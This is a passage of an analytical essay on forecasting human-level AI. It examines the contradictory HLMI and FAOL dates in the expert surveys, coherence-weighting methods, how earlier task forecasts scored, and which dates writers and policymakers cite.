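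Any shared probability between 22.7% and 26.0% would also beat the survey's pair in all three cases. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Under it, the nearest coherent pair is 21.4% for both, the probability whose odds are the geometric mean of the survey pair's odds. Starting from the median answers, 30% and 2%, instead of the means would give 16% for both under squared error.

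This argument depends on HLMI implying FAOL. If "task" means something smaller than a job, machines might do every task by 2043 but not every occupation. The survey's answers would then score 0.442 and the adjusted pair a worse 0.640. Someone who doubts the implication therefore has no reason to make the adjustment.

### Coherent and still wrong

The guarantee covers only the total score for both milestones. If neither arrives by 2043, the adjustment improves the HLMI score from 0.120 to 0.055 but worsens the FAOL score from 0.015 to 0.055. If both arrive by then, the FAOL score improves and the HLMI score worsens. A planner who cares about only one milestone therefore can't be sure that the adjusted forecast will be more accurate than the original.

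We also can't tell from the theorem which original answer was closer to the truth. A reader could coherently trust the FAOL group and use 12.3% for both milestones, or trust the HLMI group and use 34.7%. The FAOL figure would score 0.030 if neither milestone happened and 1.538 if both did, while the HLMI figure would score 0.241 and 0.853. The compromise of 23.5% would score between the two in both cases. Choosing among the three requires evidence about AI or about the respondents.

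A coherent forecast can also be much worse than an incoherent one. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to both questions scores 0.5 whatever happens. If neither milestone arrives, the survey's contradictory answers score 0.136, which is far better. The theorem compares an incoherent forecast with a repaired version of itself, so we need experiments to find out whether people who contradict themselves know less than people who don't.

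### Do people who contradict themselves know less?

In several early studies, between 1987 and 1994, George Wright and colleagues found no consistent correlation between the coherence of people's judgments and their accuracy. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue that these studies had too few participants to detect one. The measures of coherence and accuracy also didn't match, since opposite errors cancelled out in the first but added up in the second. Later studies did find correlations, including one of predictions about who would win baseball's 2011 championship. Superforecasters, the top 2% in a large tournament on geopolitical questions, also did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

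If incoherence is a sign of ignorance, we can improve a group's average by giving incoherent members less weight. The usual method first finds the coherent set of probabilities y nearest to a person's stated probabilities p, and measures the distance between them:

ι = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²]

The person's weight then falls as ι rises, for example as e^(−βι), where the analyst chooses β. With β = 0, everybody counts equally. A person whose two answers matched the survey's averages would have an ι of 0.158 and, with β = 10, would get about a fifth of the weight of someone perfectly coherent.

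*Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* (Predd and others, 2008) describes a way to combine incoherent experts' forecasts, even when some experts skip questions. It reports "competitive forecasting gains" over rival methods on real forecasts, which Collins and colleagues say were about sports and the economy. *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty* (2009) argues for giving more weight to coherent judges and tests this approach on collected and simulated data.

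The largest test used estimates about the 2008 US presidential election. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) combined nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people and reports that weighting significantly improved accuracy. With a sample that large, even a small improvement could be significant.

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and others found that weighting judgments by their coherence improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average. The 58 participants, all psychology undergraduates, judged statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. For one topic, a student gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one or the other. If the answers are coherent, the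 probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin add up to the probability that it was one of the two.

In one experiment, 28 students judged the four statements on each topic in a row. In the other, 30 students judged related statements about 60 questions apart. Weighting worked better when the statements were far apart. Collins and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, think this is because students who see the statements together can make their answers add up without knowing anything about the topic. When the statements are far apart, few students remember their earlier numbers. A student who knows, for example, that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will still give consistent answers, because correct answers can't contradict one another.

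The reanalysis repeatedly drew groups of up to 100 from the students' answers, sometimes including the same student more than once, and compared several weighting formulas. The best of the many combinations reduced the average error by 21.4%. Error was the unsquared difference between the probability and the truth, a measure that rewards exaggeration. The steepest weights tended to favor people who were both coherent and certain, so some of the 21.4% may come from their certainty. But the choice of measure can't explain the whole effect, because the students' answers also improved in the original study, which used squared error.

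Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people reasoned about two species of turtle on an imaginary island that looked the same but carried certain genes at different rates. Participants were given some probabilities and had to work out others, such as the chance that a turtle with a given gene belonged to a given species. In these experiments, weighting cut the error by up to 38.0%. This larger effect is less surprising, because the right answers follow from the rules of probability, so breaking the rules means getting an answer wrong.

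The researchers then tried weighting each answer by how coherent the person had been on other questions. For the general-knowledge topics, they used the student's coherence on the remaining 59 topics. Most of the benefit disappeared, and the rest was unreliable. In the turtle experiments, this kind of weighting usually helped, but much less than weighting by the coherence of the answers themselves. So on general-knowledge questions, a contradiction seems to be more a sign that someone doesn't know that particular answer than that they are a poor judge in general.

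Weighting can also favor people who have no opinion. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question. Their average error was about 25 percentage points, but the formula gave them a high weight because their answers were coherent. With the steepest weights, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 in one version of the task, because the larger groups were more likely to include one of these participants.

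*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports an earlier experiment that combined coherence weighting with a different way of asking for probabilities. For some estimates, people compared events instead of stating a probability for each. The evidence as a whole supports weighting when someone in the group knows the answer or when the answer can be calculated.

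### From moon landings to 2043

No respondent knows the date of HLMI, so nobody can be coherent simply by remembering it, as a student can with Armstrong, and nobody can derive it from given probabilities. The election study is a closer comparison because nobody knew the result in advance, but its forecasters had polls and the record of earlier elections, and there is no comparable record for the automation of all labour.

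Knowledge of a distant subject could still make people's forecasts more coherent. A respondent who has thought carefully about which kinds of work will be hardest to automate should be able to put the dates for surgeons, AI researchers and FAOL in a sensible order. But her dates may be no more accurate, because a consistent theory can still be off by 50 years, and we won't be able to check it against outcomes soon.

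Analysts can't weight individuals by whether their HLMI and FAOL dates are consistent, because nobody gave both. The nearest substitute is to check consistency within the FAOL group, whose members also gave forecasts for four jobs in the same format. FAOL includes surgery, so nobody should think FAOL more likely by a given year than the automation of surgeons. Analysts could give less weight to people who broke this rule and see whether the FAOL date changes.

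This check would favour late dates, though, because someone who gives FAOL a probability of 0% passes no matter what she says about surgeons. According to Adamczewski's tables, at least 15% of those who answered the FAOL question in the fixed-years format gave it no chance within 50 years. Some of them may have good reasons, but the formula would treat them much like the four people who answered 50% to everything. The result would be more interesting if the date moved earlier despite this bias.

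Unlike weighting people, repairing the contradiction can be done between groups. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes how to collect different judges' forecasts of different events in a single list and find the nearest coherent list. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) traces the approach to the principle of "minimal mutilation", which means changing the experts' numbers as little as coherence allows. For this purpose, members of the HLMI and FAOL groups count as experts who abstained from the other group's question.

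Whether the result is a good estimate depends on what caused the contradiction. If each number is a coherent probability plus random noise of equal size, the nearest coherent list is the most likely set of original probabilities. But averaging over hundreds of respondents has already removed most of the noise. The remaining contradiction is probably an effect of the questions, which shifted the answers of whole groups in one direction. In that case, 23.5% is a good estimate only if the two questions shifted answers by about the same amount in opposite directions.

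The method can also weight either each question or each respondent equally. Answers about HLMI made up 69% of those analysed in 2023. If the fixed-years answers divide in the same proportion, weighting respondents equally gives about 27.7% for both milestones instead of 23.5%. Adamczewski faced the same choice with his pooled forecast.

When each expert answers both questions, the order of the steps can matter too. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) examines whether to combine the experts' forecasts before or after repairing them. Suppose one person gives HLMI 40% and FAOL 10%, and another gives HLMI 10% and FAOL 40%. Averaging first produces 25% for both, which needs no repair but hides the first person's contradiction. Repairing first changes that person's answers to 25% each and leaves the other's alone, so the averages become 17.5% for HLMI and 32.5% for FAOL.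 ESPAI allows only the first procedure, since it has no individual pairs to repair.

### Coherence checks in a survey of economists

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about AI and the US economy that did collect enough from each person to look for contradictions. It was run for the Forecasting Research Institute and several partner institutions between October 2025 and February 2026. The final samples contained 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, compared with about 16 minutes for ESPAI, and the economists and AI experts received $100 an hour.

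Participants forecast quantities such as economic growth and the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). They gave one overall forecast and separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Because the three scenarios were supposed to cover every possibility, the overall forecast had to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios can't expect 5% overall.

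The team also checked that the probabilities of the scenarios added up to 100%, and compared each overall forecast with the probability-weighted average of the scenario forecasts. It flagged people whose forecast for the moderate scenario fell outside the range between their slow and rapid forecasts, or who had AI pushing an outcome in opposite directions in 2030 and 2050. It also flagged forecasts in which the unemployment rate and the shares of white-collar, blue-collar and service work totaled more than 100%.

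Some rules tested plausibility more than coherence. The researchers flagged forecasts of annual growth below −2% or above 30%, and anyone who disagreed with more than 85% of the other participants about the direction of AI's effect. A well-informed dissenter could trigger both flags, and the researchers acknowledged that many reasonable forecasts might trigger one. They wanted to make sure such answers were intentional.

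The comparison with the weighted average, by contrast, was very lenient. As printed, the rule flags an answer only if the difference is more than five times the overall forecast. It would flag a person who expected 2.5% growth overall only if her scenario forecasts implied more than 15% or less than −10%. It could never flag a forecast of around 60% for a participation rate, because the difference would have to exceed 300 percentage points.

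The researchers emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers they had flagged, listing those answers and explaining the rule. Revising them was optional, and participants who spent substantial time on it could receive another $50. The team did not contact members of the public. If a person's overall forecast still lay outside the range of their scenario forecasts, the team removed all of that person's forecasts for that outcome and year. This was the only ground for exclusion.

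The table shows how many people remained in the main comparisons, which required usable forecasts for both 2030 and 2050. It also shows the median forecasts for the rapid scenario before and after the whole procedure.

| Group | All | Kept for growth | Kept for participation | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 | 3.5% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 3.5% | 55.5% → 55.0% |
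| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 | 4.0% → 3.7% | 5.4% → 5.3% | 55.0% → 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 | 3.9% → 3.7% | 4.5% → 4.0% | 53.5% → 54.6% |
| Public | 401 | 261 | 226 | 3.8% → 3.5% | 5.0% → 4.5% | 57.0% → 57.7% |

The procedure removed between 7% and 13% of each expert group, but 35% of the public for growth forecasts and 44% for participation forecasts. Only the experts and superforecasters had a chance to correct their answers, so the difference doesn't show that experts are that much more coherent. Some experts' overall forecasts were still outside their own ranges after eight hours of paid work and a personal email.

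The medians hardly changed. The economists' overall growth forecast stayed at 2.5% for both years, and even in the rapid scenario no group's growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point. The public's results show the effect of excluding people most clearly, since nobody in that group revised anything. Dropping more than a third of them lowered the forecast for growth to 2050 from 5.0% to 4.5%. The people who contradicted themselves apparently didn't hold very different views from the rest.

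The economists' survey doesn't show that contradictions are harmless in ESPAI. It contained scattered individual mistakes, which have little effect on a median. In ESPAI the contradiction is between the group averages themselves, and it would persist if the analysts excluded every respondent who gave incoherent answers. AI Impacts already removes answers in which the probability falls over time, and the 69-year gap remains.

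The small changes also don't show whether the checks made the forecasts more accurate, since the outcomes for 2030 and 2050 are unknown. The survey also asked participants to forecast US unemployment and inflation for March 2026, which allows an earlier test. If the researchers kept the answers from before the emails, they could compare the errors of people who had triggered a flag with the errors of those who hadn't. They would need those original answers because, as with the moon-landing statements, coherence is a poor sign of knowledge once someone has pointed out the contradiction.

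## How earlier survey forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score the HLMI and FAOL dates yet, because neither milestone has arrived. But ESPAI respondents also forecast narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at poker, and many of those dates have passed. In 2017, Grace and colleagues wrote that the tasks forecast for the following decade would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

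The 2016 questionnaire listed 32 tasks, and at least 24 people judged each one. The aggregate forecasts gave 20 tasks an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. If the median answer is informative, as the survey's defenders hold, about as many tasks should have become feasible as the forecasts implied, and those respondents expected soonest should mostly have come first.

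### Ten successes out of 32

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked which of the survey's 32 tasks labs had achieved by February 2023. The survey counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore assumed that anything a lab had publicly done by February 2023 had been feasible a year earlier, and he compared the outcomes with the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that labs had achieved 10 of the tasks, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. He estimated that respondents had expected about 9.

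They could have been right about the number of tasks but wrong about which ones, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score, this time averaged over the tasks. It came to 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

He rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, which put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. Ten tasks had been achieved, and by our calculation only two combinations give a score that rounds to 0.19: five of the 24 unlikely tasks and five of the eight likelier ones, or four of the 24 and six of the eight. Either way, labs had achieved the likelier tasks at least three times as often as the others. If the ten successes had been spread at random across the 32 tasks, five or more would have fallen among those eight only about 4% of the time.

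So respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first, but it improved their score only modestly. A forecaster who expected nine successes without knowing which, and gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The version of Levermore (2023) on AI Impacts' site gives the experts 0.21 instead of 0.19, which would leave them almost no advantage. Levermore's rounding makes their score worse, and he thinks his shortcuts raise it by 5% to 10%. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks and got 0.31, which makes the experts look much better, but he shuffled them only once, and the average shuffle would score about 0.27.

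Levermore then tested whether respondents had generally been too optimistic or too pessimistic. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted waits by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, so he found no sign of a general bias. Even multiplying the waits by 1.2 would have given a score of 0.25. That last result is probably partly due to the rounding, because people like round numbers. An answer of exactly five years counts as a 50% chance within five and a half years, but multiplying it by 1.2 makes it six years, which counts as a 10% chance within the same period.

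### Eight tasks, early and late

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The table tracks eight tasks from the 2016 and 2023 lists. They were chosen to cover those four areas plus mathematics and machine learning, and to include dates before and after October 2026, regardless of whether anyone had achieved the task. Each 2016 date is mid-2016 plus the median forecast wait.

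| Task | Survey | 50% date | Evidence about the outcome | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 2016 | Early 2022 | Apparently still ahead in October 2023, so the forecast was too early | Grace and colleagues |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2016 | Early 2023 | Apparently still ahead in October 2023, so the forecast was too early | Grace and colleagues |
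| Write a history essay that would get high grades at school | 2016 | Early 2026 | GPT-4 probably did it in March 2023, about three years early | Levermore |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2016 | 2028 | Forecast not yet due | – |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | An AI won silver in a different contest in 2024, so the forecast was probably far too late | Grace and colleagues |
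| Fine-tune an open-source language model | 2023 | By 2028 | Probably feasible by 2026 | *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* |
| Build a website that handles payments | 2023 | By 2028 | Forecast not yet due | – |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2023 | After 2033 | Probably close by 2026, so the forecast looks too late | *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* |

The evidence for several of these rows is indirect. In their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues describe the laundry and Atari tasks as ones that "imply substantial progress", which suggests that they didn't think AI could do them yet. For the Putnam, they cite AlphaProof, an AI system that won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. The Olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates, so the medal isn't conclusive, but it makes 2050 look very late. The 2023 respondents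 had already moved their Putnam forecast to within ten years. The two machine-learning verdicts rest on the claim that leading companies are close to handing the execution of AI research to machines. Such a company could presumably have a machine fine-tune a model, though it may not have tested this under the survey's exact conditions.

Even an ordinary task like writing a school essay is hard to score. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader graded a GPT-3.5 essay and decided it fell just short of a high mark. Levermore replied that he thought GPT-4 met the standard. He thought its abilities had existed by February 2023, but he left the score unchanged because he was counting only what labs had made public.

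His reply also shows why the survey's definition is hard for outsiders to check. A task can be feasible without anyone having demonstrated it publicly. A rich lab might have been able to build a laundry robot years ago but chosen to work on something else. The date of a published achievement is therefore only the latest date by which the task became feasible. Judging forecasts against that date makes them look earlier, relative to when the task actually became feasible, than they were.

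Looking only at achieved tasks creates an error in the other direction. Suppose researchers forecast four tasks for 2028, and the tasks arrive in 2022, 2025, 2031 and 2034. The average is 2028, so the researchers have no overall bias. But someone who checks in 2026 and counts only the achieved tasks will find two, which arrived an average of four and a half years early, and will conclude that researchers are far too pessimistic. Levermore avoided this error by scoring all 32 tasks on one date, including the 22 that nobody had achieved.

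The table is only partly protected against this error. The Putnam forecast runs to 2050, so the only outcome anyone could document by now is that the milestone was reached early. The same is true of the forecast for replicating a study. The laundry, Atari and essay forecasts are the fairest tests because their dates have passed, and two of those three dates were too early.

The choice of questions also affects how accurate other forecasters appear. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reviews 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical AI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus and finds that the platform's forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. It disputes an earlier analysis, which covered only a small subset of the questions and gave the platform's users a Brier score of 0.237, barely better than answering 50% every time.

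### A bias or a scatter

A survey can still be useful if its forecasts are consistently biased in one direction. If experts always expected tasks to take twice as long as they do, for example, a reader could halve their estimates and get good forecasts. But if AI achieves some tasks much earlier than forecast and others much later, no such correction works, and the critics have a stronger case.

The 2016 answers look more like the second situation. Respondents expected the school essay to take 9.6 years, but it took at most about 6.8, so that forecast should be multiplied by roughly 0.7 or less. They expected laundry to take 5.6 years, but it apparently took more than 7.4, so that forecast should be multiplied by at least 1.3. This fits Levermore's finding that no single shift applied to all the forecasts improved the overall score.

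Writing and coding milestones came sooner than expected and robotics milestones came later, so a reader could correct the forecasts differently for each area. But this pattern was visible only in hindsight, and Levermore thought it was unclear whether it would continue.

In 2022 and 2023, 15 of 18 tasks received later dates than in the first forecasts. Some of that change was unavoidable, so it is not all evidence that researchers had come to see those forecasts as too optimistic. AI Impacts kept asking about every old task, whether or not it thought AI could already do it, and respondents answered in years from the present. The 18 tasks appear to be the ones charted in the 2017 paper, and respondents in 2016 had expected four of them (Angry Birds, poker, laundry and StarCraft) by about the middle of 2022. Those four dates had to move later even if AI had learned to do the task in the meantime.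 The other 14 could have moved either way, and 11 of them moved later.

Outcomes could also help show which answer format to trust. Levermore scored only the people who had given years, because the other group had given probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, and none of those periods had ended. The ten-year period ended in mid-2026, so the two formats can now be compared directly on all 32 tasks. For example, the group that gave years said AI would have an even chance of composing a song good enough for the US Top 40 within ten years, while the other group put the chance at 27.5%. The first answer scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, while the second scores 0.53 if AI could do it in time and 0.08 if it couldn't (lower is better).

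One song is weak evidence, but 32 tasks might show which format produces more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they averaged the two formats because earlier research gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. The answer would matter for HLMI, because forecasts from the two formats differed by 17 years in 2023. However, a result based on tasks might not fully apply to HLMI. When Levermore compared the formats on ten tasks, the fixed-years group gave later forecasts on five, the same forecasts on three and earlier ones on two.

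### An expert panel and a benchmark

Surveys about public benchmarks are easier to score than surveys about feasibility. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

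On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. By then the record had passed the public's forecast and risen 84% as much as the experts expected it to by December.

The experts' forecast could still come true if the record rose by only another 18 minutes by the end of the year. But their own figures imply that the record would double about every seven months. At that pace, it would rise from the Mythos result to about 6.6 hours by the end of December, nearly twice their forecast. The median expert was therefore probably underestimating progress on this measure, and the superforecasters did hardly any better. Part of the jump, however, may reflect when METR published its test rather than a sudden advance in AI.

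The experts' longer forecast, an even chance of eight hours by 2030, is harder to defend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes a little more than one doubling, and so does going from 3.4 to eight. The experts thus expected the first doubling to take about eight months and the second to take three or four years. Progress may well slow down that much. Or perhaps panelists answered the two questions separately and didn't notice what the answers implied together, as seems to have happened with HLMI and the AI researcher's job. (The superforecasters said 2028, which requires less of a slowdown.)

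Levermore's scoring and the METR figures both suggest that forecasters predict software milestones too late. This gives readers some reason to expect AI to do coding tasks earlier than experts predict, but neither source supports the same adjustment for robots.

### From tasks to all labour

Levermore thinks his results should move a sceptic slightly towards trusting the experts' longer timelines. He also found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years forecast well over many. His test covered five and a half years, while respondents in 2016 expected HLMI in 45 years and FAOL in 120.

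HLMI and FAOL also depend on the tasks that become feasible last, so respondents could be right about a typical task and still be wrong about both milestones. If ten tasks each had an independent 50% chance of becoming feasible by 2040, the chance of all ten would be about one in a thousand. Real tasks aren't independent, since one advance often helps with several, but the slowest tasks still matter most. On that view, laundry is a better guide to HLMI than the school essay, and the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about laundry.

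The task record also can't show whether the HLMI date or the FAOL date is closer to the truth. The two groups were formed randomly, so they should be about equally good at forecasting tasks. Even if both turned out to be excellent, one might have been asked a misleading question.

Comparing respondents within each group would be more useful. Each respondent in 2023 judged four tasks, which is too few to identify a good forecaster but enough to compare hundreds of people who did well with hundreds who did badly. If the more accurate half gave earlier HLMI dates, that would be a reason to move the aggregate forecast earlier. This method would give more weight to people who were right about AI, rather than to people whose answers were coherent. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, and more of the 2023 forecasts can be checked from 2028 onwards.

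The 2016 aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive. This is very weak evidence against the respondents, who had given that outcome a 90% chance. Someone who had given HLMI a 1% chance by 2025 would have given the same outcome 99%, so the result favours her forecast over theirs by a factor of only 1.1.

### Answers from December 2024

According to Portfolio, the latest ESPAI survey went to researchers who had published papers in 2023. Their answers date from December 2024 and were 22 months old by October 2026. They predate the Mythos result and most of the work that leading companies have handed to AI agents.

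Opinion has moved quickly over similar periods. In the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell by a quarter. If it kept falling at that rate, respondents in October 2026 would expect to wait about 11 more years, which puts HLMI around 2038 rather than 2042. This is only an extrapolation from two surveys, and other recent evidence suggests a smaller change.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, about nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panelists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of the century, such as electricity. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first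 answer.

Newer surveys don't always give earlier dates. In spring 2026 the same panel forecast when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. That should be much easier than HLMI, which includes physical work. Yet the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Together, these answers put the chance by 2050 at about 40%, while ESPAI respondents in December 2024 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. The two surveys asked different people, and the panel's question requires a majority to agree, which could add some years. Even so, the age of ESPAI's forecasts isn't enough reason to assume their dates are too late.

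## Which date researchers, explainers and policymakers use

Writers who quote the survey on human-level AI usually give the HLMI date and leave out the FAOL date. Adamczewski checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's results for works citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Of the other 13, eleven cited the survey without using any of its numbers, one mentioned only the extinction risk, and one mentioned only two narrower tasks.

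With only seven articles, the true share that give only the HLMI date, among articles that give a date, could be anywhere between 42% and nearly 100%, even if the seven had been chosen at random. They were instead the ones Google Scholar ranked highest, and all of them appeared in 2024. But if the six writers who gave a single date had chosen it by tossing a coin, the chance of all six choosing HLMI would have been 1 in 64, so the preference is probably real.

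The count can't show whether these writers picked the date that suited them. The milestones' names may explain much of the choice, since "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) sounds like human-level AI and "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like an economic event. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has also used the HLMI date. Its overview page, last updated in May 2023, says experts in the most recent surveys gave median predictions "in the 2050s" for human-level AI (AI Impacts, 2015). That matches the 2022 survey's HLMI date of 2059, but not its FAOL date of 2164.

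In the trade press, PYMNTS's headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, gives only the earlier date. VentureBeat also led with HLMI and gave the FAOL forecast further down, but it described FAOL as the point when "an occupation" becomes fully automatable. A reader would conclude that researchers expect no occupation to be fully automatable until the next century.

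### What a different date would have changed

Leaving out a date does the most harm when an argument depends on something happening by a deadline. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) relies on the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI this century, and one of its sources is what appears to be the 2016 ESPAI survey. It gives the HLMI date as 50 years after 2016 (the aggregate forecast was 45). It also quotes an earlier survey whose median respondent gave superintelligence a 75% chance within 30 years of HLMI, although that survey set an easier standard for HLMI. Adding 50 and 30 years to 2016 gives 2096, just inside the century. The FAOL date it omits, from the same ESPAI survey, is 2136, which is 36 years after the century ends even before adding the 30 years to superintelligence.

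In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, the economist Growiec (2024) concludes that such AI will most likely arrive in "one to four decades", or between 2034 and 2064. Adamczewski lists this among the articles that report only HLMI. The HLMI date of 2047 falls near the middle of Growiec's range, while the pooled date of 2073 falls nine years after it and the FAOL date of 2116 more than fifty. Growiec bases his range on past progress and economic incentives, so it doesn't depend on the survey, but he couldn't cite the FAOL answers to support it. He has since argued that the FAOL dates are the unreliable ones, which gives readers a reason for his choice that they can assess.

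The choice is less obvious for a later paper. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes transformative AI as eventually outperforming people in all economically valuable tasks "and fully automating labor". That definition combines both milestones, so two survey dates match it. The difference between them also matters for investors. A 30-year bond issued in 2024 matures in 2054, and the forecast probability of HLMI by then is above 50%, while that of FAOL is only a little above 20%.

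The best-documented dispute over the omission concerns an explainer for the general public. AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, written by a team of specialists and volunteers, opened with the claim that experts think human-level AI is likely to arrive in readers' lifetimes. It gave only one date from the 2023 survey, 2047. When the article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that the survey had also produced the date 2116, when most of us will probably be dead. Another reader pointed to the pooled forecast.

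The team added both dates but kept the opening sentence. One member acknowledged some tension between the sentence and the survey, but still thought the sentence was true on the whole. We can check the sentence against the survey by calculating the chance each forecast gives by the year a reader turns 85. The figures below are approximate because they assume that the curves rise evenly between the published points.

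| Reader's age in 2026 | Turns 85 in | HLMI | Pooled forecast | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2101 | 76% | 78% | 43% |
| 30 | 2081 | 66% | 58% | 34% |
| 50 | 2061 | 57% | 36% | 25% |

"Likely in your lifetime" is right for all three readers under the HLMI forecast and for none of them under the FAOL forecast. Under the pooled forecast, it depends on the reader's age. The current version of *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* also lists forecasts from outside this survey: a median of 2033 from the forecasting platform Metaculus, as of July 2025, and 2041 from a group of forecasters. Near the end, it more cautiously calls human-level AI "plausible" within the lifetimes of most people alive today. That would have been a better opening sentence, because it is true even if the chance is only a quarter or a third.

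Vasco Grilo, by contrast, used the pooled forecast in a forum post claiming that experts' timelines are longer than readers have been told. The HLMI date would not have supported that claim, while the FAOL date would have supported a much stronger one. The choice hardly affects the bet he offered, which is about whether superintelligent AI will arrive by the end of 2028. The HLMI forecast is still below 20% at that point, and HLMI falls short of superintelligence.

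Policy researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, gave both dates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Their main finding is that forecasts have moved earlier, which holds for HLMI and FAOL alike, so it would survive a switch from one to the other. Their misreading of FAOL as a forecast of deployment is a bigger problem. It makes the 69 years look like the time that businesses will need to adopt machines that already work, and a labour ministry might find that reassuring. (Language models drafted most of RAND's text, and the human team names conflated concepts among the recurring errors that it had to correct.)

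The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appears to cite the 2023 survey for its risk estimates rather than its timelines, since it lists the survey among works on human extinction and loss of control.

### Surveys and timeline models

Models that forecast AI from computing trends generally don't use survey dates as inputs. RAND describes the best-known one, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, as estimating when the computing power available for AI will match an anchor such as the capacity of the human brain. A later model by Tom Davidson adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Its inputs include hardware costs, training efficiency and the rate at which AI can replace human researchers. Matthew Barnett's model, which the explainer also lists, extrapolates from how AI systems' errors shrink during training. RAND's review and the explainer both present surveys alongside these models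 as a separate kind of evidence.

This separation is useful because agreement between a model and a survey would mean little if the model had started from the survey's answer. The separation is only partial, because modelers and survey respondents read the same papers. RAND warns that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

The choice between HLMI and FAOL still affects how the survey compares with other forecasts. RAND reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and computing models. The HLMI date looks somewhat more cautious than those estimates, while the FAOL date looks incompatible with them. The choice of which date to compare can be arbitrary. Davidson's model, on its "best guess" setting, gives 100% automation in 2040, seven years before the HLMI date and 76 before the FAOL date, and the phrase "100% automation"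 resembles FAOL at least as much as HLMI.

People do use survey dates in later calculations, when they already have a theory of what advanced AI would do and need to know when to expect it. The estimate of existential risk this century, for example, uses the date directly, so a 70-year error in the date carries over into the estimate.

### Rules for choosing a date

A headline or a spreadsheet cell has room for only one date, and the simplest rule is to use HLMI. The question is short, more than twice as many people answered it as answered the FAOL question, and it is about ability, which is what most people mean by human-level AI. The AISafety.info team member added that if respondents put FAOL later because of obstacles other than a lack of general ability, the HLMI date is the closer estimate of when human-level AI will exist. The team member wasn't sure this interpretation was right,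 and the late dates for AI researchers' own job are evidence against it. The larger number of respondents doesn't make the HLMI date much more reliable, because sampling error is a trivial part of the uncertainty. The question's simplicity is also a defect if people gave early dates because it let them overlook the hardest work.

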